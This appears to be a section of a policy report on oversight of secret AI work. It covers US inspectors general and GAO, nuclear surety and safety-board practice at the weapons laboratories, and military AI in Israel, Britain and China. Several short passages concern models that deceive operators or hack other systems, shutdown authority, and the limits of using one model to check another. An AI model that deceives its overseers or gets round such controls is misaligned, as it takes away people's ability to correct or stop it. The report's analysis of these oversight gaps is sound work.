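The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows misconduct such as a violation of law, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A scientist who found that managers had falsified a model's test results would have a strong case. A scientist who saw a model behave deceptively in a test, and whose managers decided to carry on, would have a harder one. If no rule required the managers to stop, the scientist would have to argue that their decision was gross mismanagement or that the danger was already specific enough. California's SB 53 similarly protects workers who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, as well as those who report violations of the act.

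Intelligence work has a separate procedure for an "urgent concern", which can include a serious problem, a false statement to Congress or retaliation. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, employees and contractors of the NSA go to the Pentagon's inspector general, and those of some other agencies go to the intelligence community's inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency's head, who must forward it to the intelligence committees within seven days. A Livermore analyst working for the Energy Department's intelligence office could probably use this procedure. An engineer who trained Chandler for weapons work probably could not, unless the concern also involved an intelligence activity.

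Secrecy can slow the process far beyond these deadlines. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. It reached congressional leaders only in February 2026, after a dispute over how to share highly classified material. The inspector general's office had not found the main allegation credible, and Gabbard's office denied wrongdoing. A nine-month delay could make a warning about a particular AI model nearly useless, because the laboratory might have already replaced the model.

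Inspectors general must normally keep a complainant's identity secret, and agency officials may not retaliate. In a small project, however, the details of a complaint may reveal who made it. If only six people can see a model's test records, managers can easily guess which of them complained. A laboratory could reduce this problem by automatically sending all serious test failures to the inspector general, so that no one has to decide to report them.

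The reporting system can also fail. In September 2025, the White House budget office withheld money from the council that coordinates inspectors general, shutting the council down for more than a month. According to the Congressional Research Service, the shutdown took offline many audit reports and several web portals where people could report waste, fraud and abuse.

### Could they audit a model's behaviour?

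Inspectors general and GAO are good at checking whether an organisation followed its own rules. GAO found that the Pentagon's council had stopped meeting, a lapse that would have been hard to detect by testing a model. The Energy Department's inspector general has also questioned letting laboratory contractors' own auditors check the costs those contractors charge the government. Similar audits could reveal that a laboratory had skipped a required test or kept old copies of a model it had promised to delete. Such failures may be more common than scheming by a model, and they can be just as serious if they expose weapons data.

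Auditors would find it harder to judge whether a model is safe when the rules do not define safety. GAO has a framework of practices for designing, deploying and continuously monitoring AI, which auditors could use at a weapons laboratory now. They could check whether staff had documented the training data, measured performance and watched the system in use. But the framework does not set an acceptable rate of leaked secrets or a level of hacking ability that should halt training. NSPM-11 requires AI to be steerable and controllable but does not set such limits either. The laboratory or NNSA would have to set thresholds before an auditor could check the results against them.

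To get independent results, auditors would also need people who can test models. GAO has scientists and engineers, and the intelligence community's inspector general can hire outside specialists under contract. An office could begin with a small team of cleared testers instead of building a large laboratory. The testers would need time with the model, permission to see weapons data and a computer that the developers did not control. Without these, the auditors would rely on the developers' test records, which might leave out the model's most worrying behaviour.

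An audit report on one version of a model may arrive after the laboratory has stopped using that version. GAO's Responsible AI audit took 25 months. When it began in September 2024, OpenAI had just released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. By the time GAO finished, Los Alamos had been running o3, a later model, for more than a year. Inspections can be faster, and a slow audit can still reveal lasting problems such as unfilled posts.

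Neither an inspector general nor GAO can order a laboratory to stop training a model or switch one off. They must persuade the Secretary of Energy, the laboratory or Congress to act. A seven-day letter would put pressure on the Secretary, and Congress could cut off funding, but even a fast vote would be too late if a model was already breaking into other systems. Someone at the laboratory must be able to stop it at once. An inspector general could check beforehand that the laboratory has given a specific person this authority, that staff know whom to call, and that the shutdown works.

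## How the weapons laboratories oversee nuclear safety

The Energy Department has long had safety rules for nuclear explosives. Its orders set numerical limits, require a review before work starts and state when work must stop. It has not published comparable rules for AI models. Most hands-on work with complete nuclear explosives takes place at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where a contractor's staff assemble, refurbish and dismantle warheads. The weapons laboratories design those warheads and must agree to the procedures. Los Alamos also handles large amounts of plutonium at its own site.

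### Surety rules and safety studies

The Department of Energy uses "surety" to mean a weapon's safety, security and protection against unauthorised use. Its current rules, in *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), date from 5 August 2026. Every credible chain of events that could end in an unintended nuclear detonation must have a "positive measure", such as a design feature or a procedure, that would break it. A second, independent measure must break the chain if the first fails. Engineers should remove a hazard if they can, control it with hardware if they can't, and rely on procedures only when hardware won't do.

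Most of the benefit of a second safety measure depends on its failing independently of the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each measure fails once in 1,000 times. If the failures are unrelated, both measures fail together once in a million times. But if whatever defeats the first measure, such as a fire, also defeats the second measure half the time, both fail together once in 2,000 times.

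The order also sets limits for new and refurbished designs. In normal conditions, the chance that a weapon detonates prematurely must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. For a stockpile of 4,000 weapons, the chance that any of them does so is then at most about four in a million. In an accident, the limit for each weapon is one in a million. If a weapon's high explosive goes off from a single point, as it might if a bullet struck it, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must also be no more than one in a million.

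Nobody could confirm such figures by testing whole weapons, since that would take billions of them. Designers instead combine component tests with calculations of how materials behave. In a fire, for example, a part the weapon needs to detonate should fail before the barrier that keeps electricity away from the detonators.

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) describes how operations are approved. A project team designs the work and writes the procedures, and the laboratory that designed the weapon reviews them. A Nuclear Explosive Safety Study Group then judges whether the protective measures are adequate. An older Department of Energy standard (2001) described these reviews as involving experts from the laboratories, headquarters, field offices and contractors. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA)'s *Supplemental Directive* (2017) adds minimum staffing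 and certification rules for each group. Work cannot begin until the group has finished its review and the project has resolved any finding that the operation fails a safety standard. NNSA periodically re-evaluates approved operations.

Any proposed change to a procedure, tool or building needs its own safety evaluation before it takes effect. New knowledge, such as data showing that an explosive reacts to shock differently than designers thought, can also trigger an evaluation. If technicians find a weapon in a condition that their procedures do not cover, they must stop, leave it safe and stable, and wait for written instructions from the design laboratory. Nobody may be with an unprotected nuclear explosive unless a second person is present who understands the task well enough to notice a mistake or a deliberate wrong act.

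These reviewers are independent of the project, but most are not independent of NNSA. An NNSA official, the Chief of Defense Nuclear Safety, oversees the evaluations. The head of the weapons programme can approve exemptions from either order if a second authority agrees. If an operation lacks the second independent measure, the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security, who also runs NNSA, can still approve it after finding that other means make it safe enough. NNSA, which is under pressure to produce weapons, therefore has some freedom to relax its own rules.

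### Peer review and the directors' letters

The government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two still check each other's nuclear designs. These checks have mattered more since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, because designers now have to use calculations and smaller experiments to predict how an ageing warhead would perform. Each laboratory has its own designers and computer codes, so an error at one may not recur at the other. Reviewers also have a motive to look hard, because finding a flaw in a rival's warhead can help their own reputation.

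Sandia has no direct rival to review its work, because no other American laboratory engineers the same range of non-nuclear warhead parts. It can use separate teams of its own staff and bring in experts from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, but these reviewers are less likely than a rival's staff to have built a competing version of what they are reviewing.

Once a year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories each report on whether their laboratory's weapons are safe and reliable, and whether an underground nuclear test is needed to settle a doubt. The practice began in the 1990s, and Congress made it law in 2002. Each director must appoint a "red team", including experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the assessment. The commander of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, makes a separate assessment. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must send the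 reports unchanged to the President, who forwards them to Congress.

The directors' letters are classified, so the public learns little from them. But a director who signs one is personally answerable for a technical judgement, and an official who dislikes that judgement cannot quietly soften it before it reaches the White House. No public rule requires a director to provide a similar statement about an AI model.

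### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

During the Cold War, the government kept outside inspectors away from its weapons plants to maximise production. Workers, neighbouring communities and the environment suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). As this came to light, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. In *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), Sosson, a senior Energy Department official, attributes the decision to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. The department both operates these sites and regulates their nuclear safety, so the board's role was to advise it from outside.

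The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviews safety at the buildings where people handle nuclear material for weapons. It does not oversee weapon design, though the law gives it access to whatever weapons information it needs for its work. According to the board's *DNFSB Board*, the President appoints five nuclear safety experts with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board also has a technical staff, including resident inspectors who work full time at Los Alamos and other major sites. The inspectors watch operations, attend meetings and write weekly reports that the board has normally published.

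The board's strongest tool is a formal public recommendation, which the Secretary of Energy must answer publicly but may reject. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* notes that the board has no regulatory authority, so it can't fine a contractor or close a building. In 2019 the board recommended safety improvements at the tritium facilities of the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the Department of Energy rejected the recommendation. Four years later the board used a separate power to demand a yearly report on what the site was doing about the hazard behind that recommendation. The department missed the April 2026 deadline for that year's report.

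The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) now has one member, Patricia Lee. It needs three for a quorum, which it lost when Joyce Connery retired in January 2025, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Thomas Summers left that October and that Lee's term ends in October 2027. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association said that the White House had still not nominated enough members.

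Before Summers left, The Spokesman-Review reported, based on a Government Accountability Office study, that the board could offer "only nonbinding advice" once it had gone a year without a quorum. It reached that point in January 2026. The board's formal recommendations were never binding, but the Secretary had to answer them. The staff still inspect and Lee still writes letters, but these letters are easier to ignore than formal recommendations.

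### The pause at Los Alamos's plutonium facility

Los Alamos makes the plutonium cores of warheads, called pits, in a building known as PF-4. If workers put too much plutonium together, or arrange it badly, it can start a chain reaction. Such an accident, called a criticality, releases a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, though it does not destroy the building. One killed a Los Alamos worker in 1958. To prevent criticality, the laboratory limits how much plutonium can be in one place and how close together the pieces can be.

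In August 2011, technicians in PF-4 broke those limits by placing eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them. No chain reaction started. According to a 2017 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, nearly all the laboratory's criticality safety engineers then left, frustrated at how managers treated their advice. NNSA's specialists pressed the laboratory to repair its criticality safety programme. The safety board's staff reviewed the programme in the spring of 2013 and found that it violated Energy Department requirements and industry standards.

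On 27 June 2013, almost two years after the photograph, the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused PF-4's main work. The board had no power to order the pause and did not send its staff's findings to NNSA until July. McMillan was himself responsible for getting the work done, and he stopped it after federal specialists and outside inspectors had made the problem hard to deny.

The laboratory restarted lower-risk activities first, beginning within months, while some of the riskiest took more than three years to resume. Before each activity resumed, staff had to check the analysis behind its plutonium limits, correct the written procedures, and show reviewers that operators could follow them. Federal officials also had to review the riskier activities. Meanwhile, the laboratory had to hire and train new criticality engineers.

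The Center for Public Integrity published an internal Los Alamos estimate from 2013 that put the cost of closing the facility at up to $1.36 million a day in lost work. Multiplying that figure by the length of the pause would overstate the total, because parts of the building resumed work long before the pause ended. The pause also delayed pit production, one of the laboratory's most important tasks.

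A director who paused a language model would give up much less, which ought to make the decision easier. But a researcher worried about a model's behaviour would often have only a few strange answers and no agreed limit to compare them with, while a criticality engineer can show that eight rods exceed a calculated limit.

### Order 140.1 and the board's access

The safety board can report only on information it has access to. In 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which gave the department more say over what information the board received. Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 2020, which limited the Secretary's power to refuse access and confirmed that the board could see internal deliberations. The department replaced the order in June 2020. GAO later found that some of the old restrictions had no basis in law, according to HSToday's *DOE and Defense Nuclear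 Facilities Safety Board Should Together Strengthen Oversight*. In 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum on how they would work together.

The 2020 act strengthened the board's right to information but also made it easier for a President to empty its seats by nominating nobody. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* explains that the act stopped most members from serving after their terms end.

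For a few years the arrangement seems to have worked. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the department had denied it nothing in the previous six months. That autumn, NNSA sites began leaving requests unanswered. On 10 March 2026 Greg Sosson and another senior official sent field offices a memorandum telling staff to withhold information whenever they believed a request might exceed the board's authority, and to refer the request to headquarters. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached the memorandum to a letter of protest in April. The two sides disagree on three main points.

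| Question | Energy Department memorandum, March 2026 | Safety board's letter, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the board needs to see | the department can refuse what it judges to be outside the board's authority | the board; the Secretary may refuse only people who lack a clearance or do not need access for their duties |
| Drafts of new safety rules | the board may not have them | the board may see them but not publish them |
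| Information about weapons | weapon safety is outside the board's functions | the board may see what it needs to oversee assembly, disassembly and testing |

The officials reasonably pointed out that the board is advisory, that many buildings at these sites contain nothing nuclear, and that the President and Secretary have a legitimate interest in private deliberation. But the board has the better argument on who decides and on drafts, because Congress changed the law in reply to the same claims in 2018. Some department staff have also argued that they need not answer a board without a quorum, but the board replies that the duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members it has.

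In a report to Congress on 10 July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed eight explicit denials of access in six months and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". NNSA had removed the board's staff from a regular safety call with its sites and had begun blacking out parts of reports from Nevada. The department had also failed to deliver a yearly report on criticality safety, the subject of the 2013 pause.

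One denial directly involved a weapons laboratory. The board's staff wanted to review the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives, because a faulty tester could send stray current into a weapon. They asked for 33 documents, 13 of them from Sandia. After two meetings, NNSA stopped cooperating on 11 March while it considered whether the subject was within the board's authority. Four months later it had not announced a decision, and the board had been unable to do the review.

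The public also lost information during the summer, when the board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive content, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The dispute over the board's access was still in the news on 23 November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board had been excluded from databases and schedules of hazardous work at the Nevada site.

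The Department of Energy is changing the underlying safety rules at the same time. On 13 August it announced revisions to its operating directives under an initiative called Project Velocity. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), the department describes the revisions as a response to decades of advice from Congress, GAO and others to simplify its rules, and promises to keep strong protections. Members of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 46 revised directives and four cancelled ones. In November they asked the department's acting inspector general to examine whether the changes weaken safety and how much influence contractors had over them. A shorter set of rules might be safer, because complicated rules can hide the important ones. But the board did not have the drafts, so it could not advise on which rules to keep.

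### Aires Tide

Aires Tide, a test vehicle that NNSA developed with AI, shows that the agency treats a product differently from the software behind it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* calls the 11-foot, 3D-printed vehicle "AI-designed". Researchers designed and built it between October 2025 and March 2026, and Sandia dropped a half-scale version on 19 May, according to Aerospace Testing International. NNSA calls the vehicle the Genesis Mission's first tangible demonstration, although work on it began before President Trump launched the mission in late November.

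The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Announces Aires Tide, a National Security Innovation Developed Using AI* (2026) reports two successful flight tests in May, from 32,000 feet above an Army range in Utah. NNSA says development was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, but does not describe the project used for comparison. The designers used two supercomputers, El Capitan at Livermore and Venado at Los Alamos. Venado also runs OpenAI's models, but NNSA has not said whether they were used in the design. The AI may have been a narrow tool for optimising shapes, which would raise few of the concerns that apply to a frontier model.

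The two successful flights are real but limited evidence that the vehicle works. A vehicle that failed on three flights out of four would still survive two in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Engineers can also compare measurements from the flights with their simulations, so they know more than the number of successes alone would tell them. If NNSA put a similar design into a warhead, the warhead would be subject to the surety limits and to scrutiny by the study groups and the rival laboratory's reviewers.

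No comparable public review exists for the AI. NNSA has not published which system it used, how anyone tested it, or who outside the project examined it. Brandon Williams, the NNSA Administrator, said the approach kept "human judgment firmly at the center", but did not describe what people checked. Testing the product may be enough for a prototype that falls on an empty range. It would be less reassuring for a warhead part, because a design tool could introduce a flaw that appears only in a rare accident and that a flight in normal conditions would not reveal.

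Reviewers might still catch such a flaw by calculation if they do not rely on the same tool. The Department of Energy has said that AI could also speed up certification, the process of establishing that a weapon meets its requirements. If designers and certifiers used the same model, its mistakes could go unnoticed in both design and certification. The surety order's reasoning about independent measures applies here too, though the order requires them only for operations with nuclear explosives.

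The surety rules might already extend to a design model through Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, a programme that protects weapons and the capabilities that support them against sabotage, including sabotage through digital systems. A model that shapes warhead parts could count as such a capability. However, the main text of the order does not mention AI, and protection against sabotage may not cover the ordinary errors a model can make.

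### Which safeguards would work for AI

The safety board is good evidence that outsiders can examine secret weapons work. Its staff have clearances but no production targets, and the board says that for more than three decades the department and its contractors almost always gave them what they requested. A similar team could read an AI model's test records, question its developers and watch tests. The team would need AI specialists and, after the events of 2026, a law that lets the reviewers, not the laboratory, decide what they need to see.

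Public summaries could also work for AI. For years the board published weekly notes about plutonium facilities, leaving out classified information. An inspector could report that a model had failed a test for leaking restricted information and that managers had suspended it, without describing what it leaked. Such notes would help officials at other laboratories as well as the public.

Peer review would carry over to AI only if NNSA kept one of the laboratories out of a project, which it did not do with Chandler. A laboratory director could still sign a yearly letter on each important model, with a red team's objections attached. The letter would be most useful if the director had to list in it the tests the laboratory had been unable to do.

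The numerical limits are much harder to apply to AI. Engineers can argue that the chance of an accidental detonation is one in a billion because they understand how switches, explosives and metals fail. Nobody has an equivalent theory of when a language model will reveal a secret or deceive its operators. If a model passes 10,000 test questions, its true failure rate on similar questions could still be about 3 in 10,000, and real users may ask very different questions.

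Independent checks are also difficult to achieve, because a second language model that checks the first may have learned from much of the same text and miss the same errors. Controls outside the model come closer to the nuclear standard of independence. A model on a machine with no physical connection to the internet cannot send weapons data there, and a power switch works regardless of what the model has learned. These controls do not prevent a wrong answer or a leak to an authorised user, but engineers can test them separately from the model.

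Nuclear reviews also rely on the facility changing slowly. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2025), Los Alamos's contractor submitted a new draft safety analysis for PF-4 in April 2024, and the board's staff completed their report on it in August 2025. A language model review that took as long might describe a version no longer in use. A laboratory could adopt the nuclear rule that every change needs an evaluation, but it would have to automate many of the tests or accept fewer new models.

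The hardest part of nuclear oversight to apply to AI is the physical boundary around the hazard. Plutonium stays in a building unless someone moves it, and guards can weigh what remains. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, and an ordinary training run like Chandler's sends dozens of copies between three laboratories. The safety board oversees particular buildings, so its authority would not normally extend to a supercomputer running Chandler. The board might have grounds to ask about the model if Los Alamos used it to calculate plutonium limits for PF-4, but not if designers used the same weights to work on a warhead. A similar board for AI would need authority over a model wherever the laboratories copy it.

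## Military and intelligence models in Israel, Britain and China

In the United States, inspectors general, Congress and, for nuclear buildings, the safety board can at least ask questions about a secret AI project. Other governments also build or adapt language models for military and intelligence work. The public has learned about them from leaks in Israel, official rules in Britain, and research papers and tenders in China.

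### The Unit 8200 model

Unit 8200, the signals intelligence arm of Israel's army, has trained a large language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call revealed the project in March 2025. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* cites three Israeli security sources who confirmed it. One source said the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from surveillance. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an officer who presented himself as the project's leader, had already told a conference in Tel Aviv that the team wanted all the Arabic data Israel had ever held.

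The unit first tried to use a commercial model after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it run on the unit's closed network. Existing models also handled only formal Arabic, not spoken dialects. When the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the unit recruited reservists who worked on language models at technology companies. Very little spoken Arabic exists online in written form, so the unit used its intercepts as training data. One source said even a call asking someone to come outside a school was valuable for training.

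The collection is more than 600 times the size of Sandia's first contribution to Chandler, but about one per cent of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A model trained on this text alone would probably be fluent in the dialects but reason poorly. The unit may therefore have started from an existing open model, as the American laboratories did. This is an inference, as the investigation does not name a base model or give the model's size.

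Officers would use the model to ask about particular people. Ori Goshen, a co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, said a chatbot of this kind could tell an officer whether two people had ever met, but he warned that such models often give answers that make no sense. He confirmed that some AI21 employees had worked on the project as reservists. The army already had smaller language models that translated calls into Hebrew and picked out Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation. In late 2024 the large model was still in training, and the sources did not know whether the army had begun to use it.

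Even a small error rate can mean that most of the people a tool flags are innocent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool screens three million people, of whom 3,000 are planning violence. It correctly flags 90 per cent of those 3,000 and wrongly flags one per cent of everyone else. It would then flag 2,700 people who were planning violence and nearly 30,000 who were not, so about eleven in every twelve people flagged would be innocent. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that accuracy was not the most pressing issue in the West Bank, because vague suspicion is often enough to hold a Palestinian without charge. They said the main effect of such tools is to increase the number of arrests.

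The army did not answer the journalists' specific questions. Its spokesperson said any use of technological tools goes through a "rigorous process led by professionals" to make the intelligence as accurate as possible, but did not identify those professionals. No outside body has said it reviewed the model.

### Later developments in Israel

In August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and in September disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used, which is more than any Israeli regulator is known to have done. Microsoft could do this because the recordings were on its own machines, whereas a model on the unit's closed network would not be.

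In September 2026 a film about the war in Gaza revived criticism of how the Israeli army uses AI to find targets. In *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet, Ben Kimon (2026) reports that security officials acknowledged that algorithms help to identify targets, but said that at least two people examine each one. An intelligence officer must approve the target first, they said, and then a commander in the operations branch. A senior officer rejected the film's claim that the army had approved a strike expected to kill 500 bystanders, and said that it approves strikes expected to kill a few dozen at most.

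Former users of an earlier targeting program, Lavender, gave +972 Magazine and Local Call a different account. They said that human approval was a "rubber stamp", although the army knew that the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Both accounts could be accurate, since two officers can approve a target without any independent information to check it against. The officials were describing air strikes, and did not say who checks a language model's answer before soldiers arrest someone, or who tests the software as a whole.

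According to *Robotics wars* (Swan, 2026), the army is also setting up a branch for AI and autonomous warfare, which will oversee the deployment of robotic systems in the air, on land and at sea. This might make it clearer who is responsible for such systems, but the branch will belong to the army that uses them.

### Who could examine the Israeli model

Israel strengthened its privacy regulator in the same year that the Unit 8200 project became public. An amendment in force since 14 August 2025 guarantees the independence of the Privacy Protection Authority (Library of Congress' *Israel* (2025)). The authority's inspectors can demand documents, enter the places where an organisation keeps a database, and investigate violations. But the amendment exempts the army, the police and the intelligence services from these powers (Ravia, Kaplan and Hammer's *The Knesset Enacts a Comprehensive Amendment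 to the Privacy Protection Law* (2024)). Each appoints an internal privacy inspector instead.

The regulator guides the internal inspectors, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. It could therefore tell the army's inspector what to look for in a model trained on private calls, such as whether officers with no reason to hear the calls could get their contents from the model. The inspector would still be part of the organisation that built the model. The law may also do little to help Palestinians in the West Bank, since the regulator describes its purpose as protecting Israeli residents.

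The State Comptroller, elected by Israel's parliament, the Knesset, could more plausibly be called an outside examiner. The comptroller audits the army as well as civilian ministries and can demand documents from both. In November 2024 the office published audits of the country's preparedness for AI and of cyber defence at Rafael, a state-owned arms maker (State Comptroller of Israel, *The State Comptroller Published a Report on AI and Cyber*, 2024). An audit of Unit 8200's model would fit within this work, though the office has not announced one.

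The public might never learn what such an audit found. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Audit of Aerial Defense in the Defense Establishment* (2025) consists of a title and two short paragraphs. They say that the office carried out the audit, heard the government's reasons for secrecy, consulted security officials and the Knesset's speaker, and decided not to publish the report or give it to the Knesset. Secrecy about air defence is understandable during a war. The same procedure could keep an audit of the Unit 8200 model from the public and even from most members of parliament, although the army would still receive the criticism.

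The Jerusalem Post reported that court proceedings had stalled the comptroller's wider reviews of the failures around the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, including intelligence failures. Unit 8200's work before the attack would be central to any such review.

### Britain's rules for dependable AI

Britain has published much more about its rules than about its models. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) sets requirements for all AI that the ministry develops or uses. It covers language models, except for ordinary office assistants where the risk is low. The requirements apply from early research to disposal, so a British laboratory could not avoid them by calling a model like Chandler a prototype.

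Each use of AI needs a risk rating that combines the likelihood and severity of harm. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | the organisation running the project, such as the Army |
| Major | a committee for the whole ministry, such as the one that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | the ministry's second most senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

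Teams rate the risk that remains after safeguards, assuming the safeguards work. This is a weakness for language models, whose safeguards often fail in ways developers did not expect. A team that trusted its filters too much could rate a dangerous model as moderate risk, and the ministry-wide committee would then not have to approve it. The ministry partly compensates by giving special attention to AI in weapons and to "novel and contentious" uses, which teams must refer to its AI policy unit if the ethical risk is high enough.

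JSP 936 deals with adapted models more directly than any of the public American rules. Before a model is reused or retrained, the official responsible for the risk must have enough information about its known errors and weaknesses. After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new, in case the training has damaged something that used to work. A model developed from classified data must be classified at least as highly as those data, and its owners must consider whether the combination is more sensitive still. Anyone adapting a commercial model for secret work would have to meet all these requirements. A separate team is supposed to verify the finished model on data that the developers did not use.

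If severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or a "catastrophic" risk is present, JSP 936 also requires staff to safely halt development or use until they can manage the risk. The American memorandum, NSPM-11, contains no public equivalent that covers development. JSP 936 does not define a catastrophic risk or name the person who must order the halt, and it does not mention scheming. Its tests depend on a team being able to describe the conditions in which a system will operate, which is hard to do for a chatbot.

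The rules' effect depends largely on how strictly the ministry applies them. It calls them an "aiming point" and lets organisations that cannot yet comply assess the risk and plan how to comply. JSP 936 recommends independent ethics assurance for large or ethically risky projects but does not require it. Staff must monitor a model's performance at "an appropriate rate", which depends on the context. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that a system that tested well can fail six months later as its data or its adversaries change. The ministry still buys AI through a process designed for physical equipment.

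The detailed method for assessing risk is not public. *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a project with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes it as a toolkit that outsiders can consult only through a contact in the ministry or the laboratory. Outsiders can read who approves a severe risk, but without such a contact they cannot see how a team rates risks as severe.

### Which British laboratories the rules cover

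JSP 936 requires every organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence to name a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must report each year on whether the organisation follows the rules and have evidence that auditors can check. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have named one, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. The ministry has owned and run the weapons establishment directly since 2021, when it ended a contract with a consortium led by Lockheed Martin. JSP 936 has no published exemption for warhead work, so it presumably applies to AI models that help design warheads.

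These officers make sure their organisations have suitable procedures, but they do not test or certify AI systems themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the role as "strategic and facilitative". At the weapons establishment, the officer could insist that a separate team test a model and could raise a dispute with the ministry. But the officer works for the same organisation as the model's builders and relies on others for technical evidence. The ministry judged in October 2025 that its approach was still at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management.

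The ministry also has an AI ethics panel with members from universities, industry and civil society, some of them critics of military AI. By October 2025 it had met ten times and reviewed draft policies and real cases. It can give advice but cannot demand to see a particular model or stop its use. Even so, few defence ministries regularly show their work to people who may disapprove of it.

The AI Security Institute, part of the science department, is the obvious technical examiner outside the ministry. It has no statutory right to test a model at the weapons establishment or in an intelligence agency, so it would need an invitation. In February 2025 the government said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on the risks of frontier AI. That gives the two bodies a reason to share methods and staff, and would make an invitation easier to arrange.

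### Oversight of the British intelligence agencies

JSP 936 does not bind MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They answer to the Home and Foreign Secretaries, not the Defence Secretary. British intelligence agencies are developing their own language models, according to +972 Magazine, though they have published few details.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the three agencies under a 2013 law. It has nine members from both chambers, none of them ministers, and it examines the agencies' spending, administration and policies. Members could ask GCHQ what data it had used to train a model, who had tested the model and what they had found. The agencies must normally answer, but a minister can refuse on national security grounds. The committee can examine an operation only in limited circumstances, mainly when it is over and of significant national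 interest. The Prime Minister can also keep material out of the committee's published reports.

The committee has a small staff and no laboratory, so it could read a test report but would struggle to tell if the test was poor. Its remit also excludes the nuclear weapons establishment, which the Commons Defence Committee oversees without a comparable legal right to secret information.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has stronger powers to inspect a model directly. The commissioner is a senior judge who checks how public bodies use surveillance powers, including GCHQ's bulk collection of communications. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, agency staff must give the commissioner any required documents and access to "apparatus, systems or other facilities". A model trained on intercepted calls would seem to be such a system, though the Act does not mention language models and no published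 case has tested this. The commissioner also has a panel of technology advisers who could help interpret the findings.

If GCHQ built a model like Unit 8200's, the commissioner could ask whether the agency had legal authority to train it on the calls and whether the model repeated them to the wrong people. The commissioner would have less reason to test it for hacking ability or deception, because the law is about intrusion into privacy.

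### What Chinese papers and tenders show

Chinese military institutes have published some research on language models. In November 2024 Reuters described a paper by six researchers about ChatBIT, a model for military questions and intelligence analysis. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers built ChatBIT by further training the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, one of Meta's openly published models, on about 100,000 military dialogues.

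ChatBIT's developers reported that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. They hoped to extend it to planning, training simulations and command decisions. It is not known whether any unit has used it. The base model is far below the frontier. By the usual estimate, Meta used about 1.6 × 10^23 computing operations to train it, less than a six-hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

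Meta told Reuters that military use broke its licence terms and that the Chinese army had no permission. Meta had no practical way to enforce those terms. ChatBIT and Chandler were made in much the same way from the same family of models.

Procurement records suggest that the army has since turned to Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from military bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A US official had earlier counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records, but that count included defence companies. A tender shows what an office wanted to buy, not what it received or whether the product worked. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so military engineers could install a model without leaving a purchase record. The army is probably adapting DeepSeek's models on closed networks, but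 the records do not show how many or with what data.

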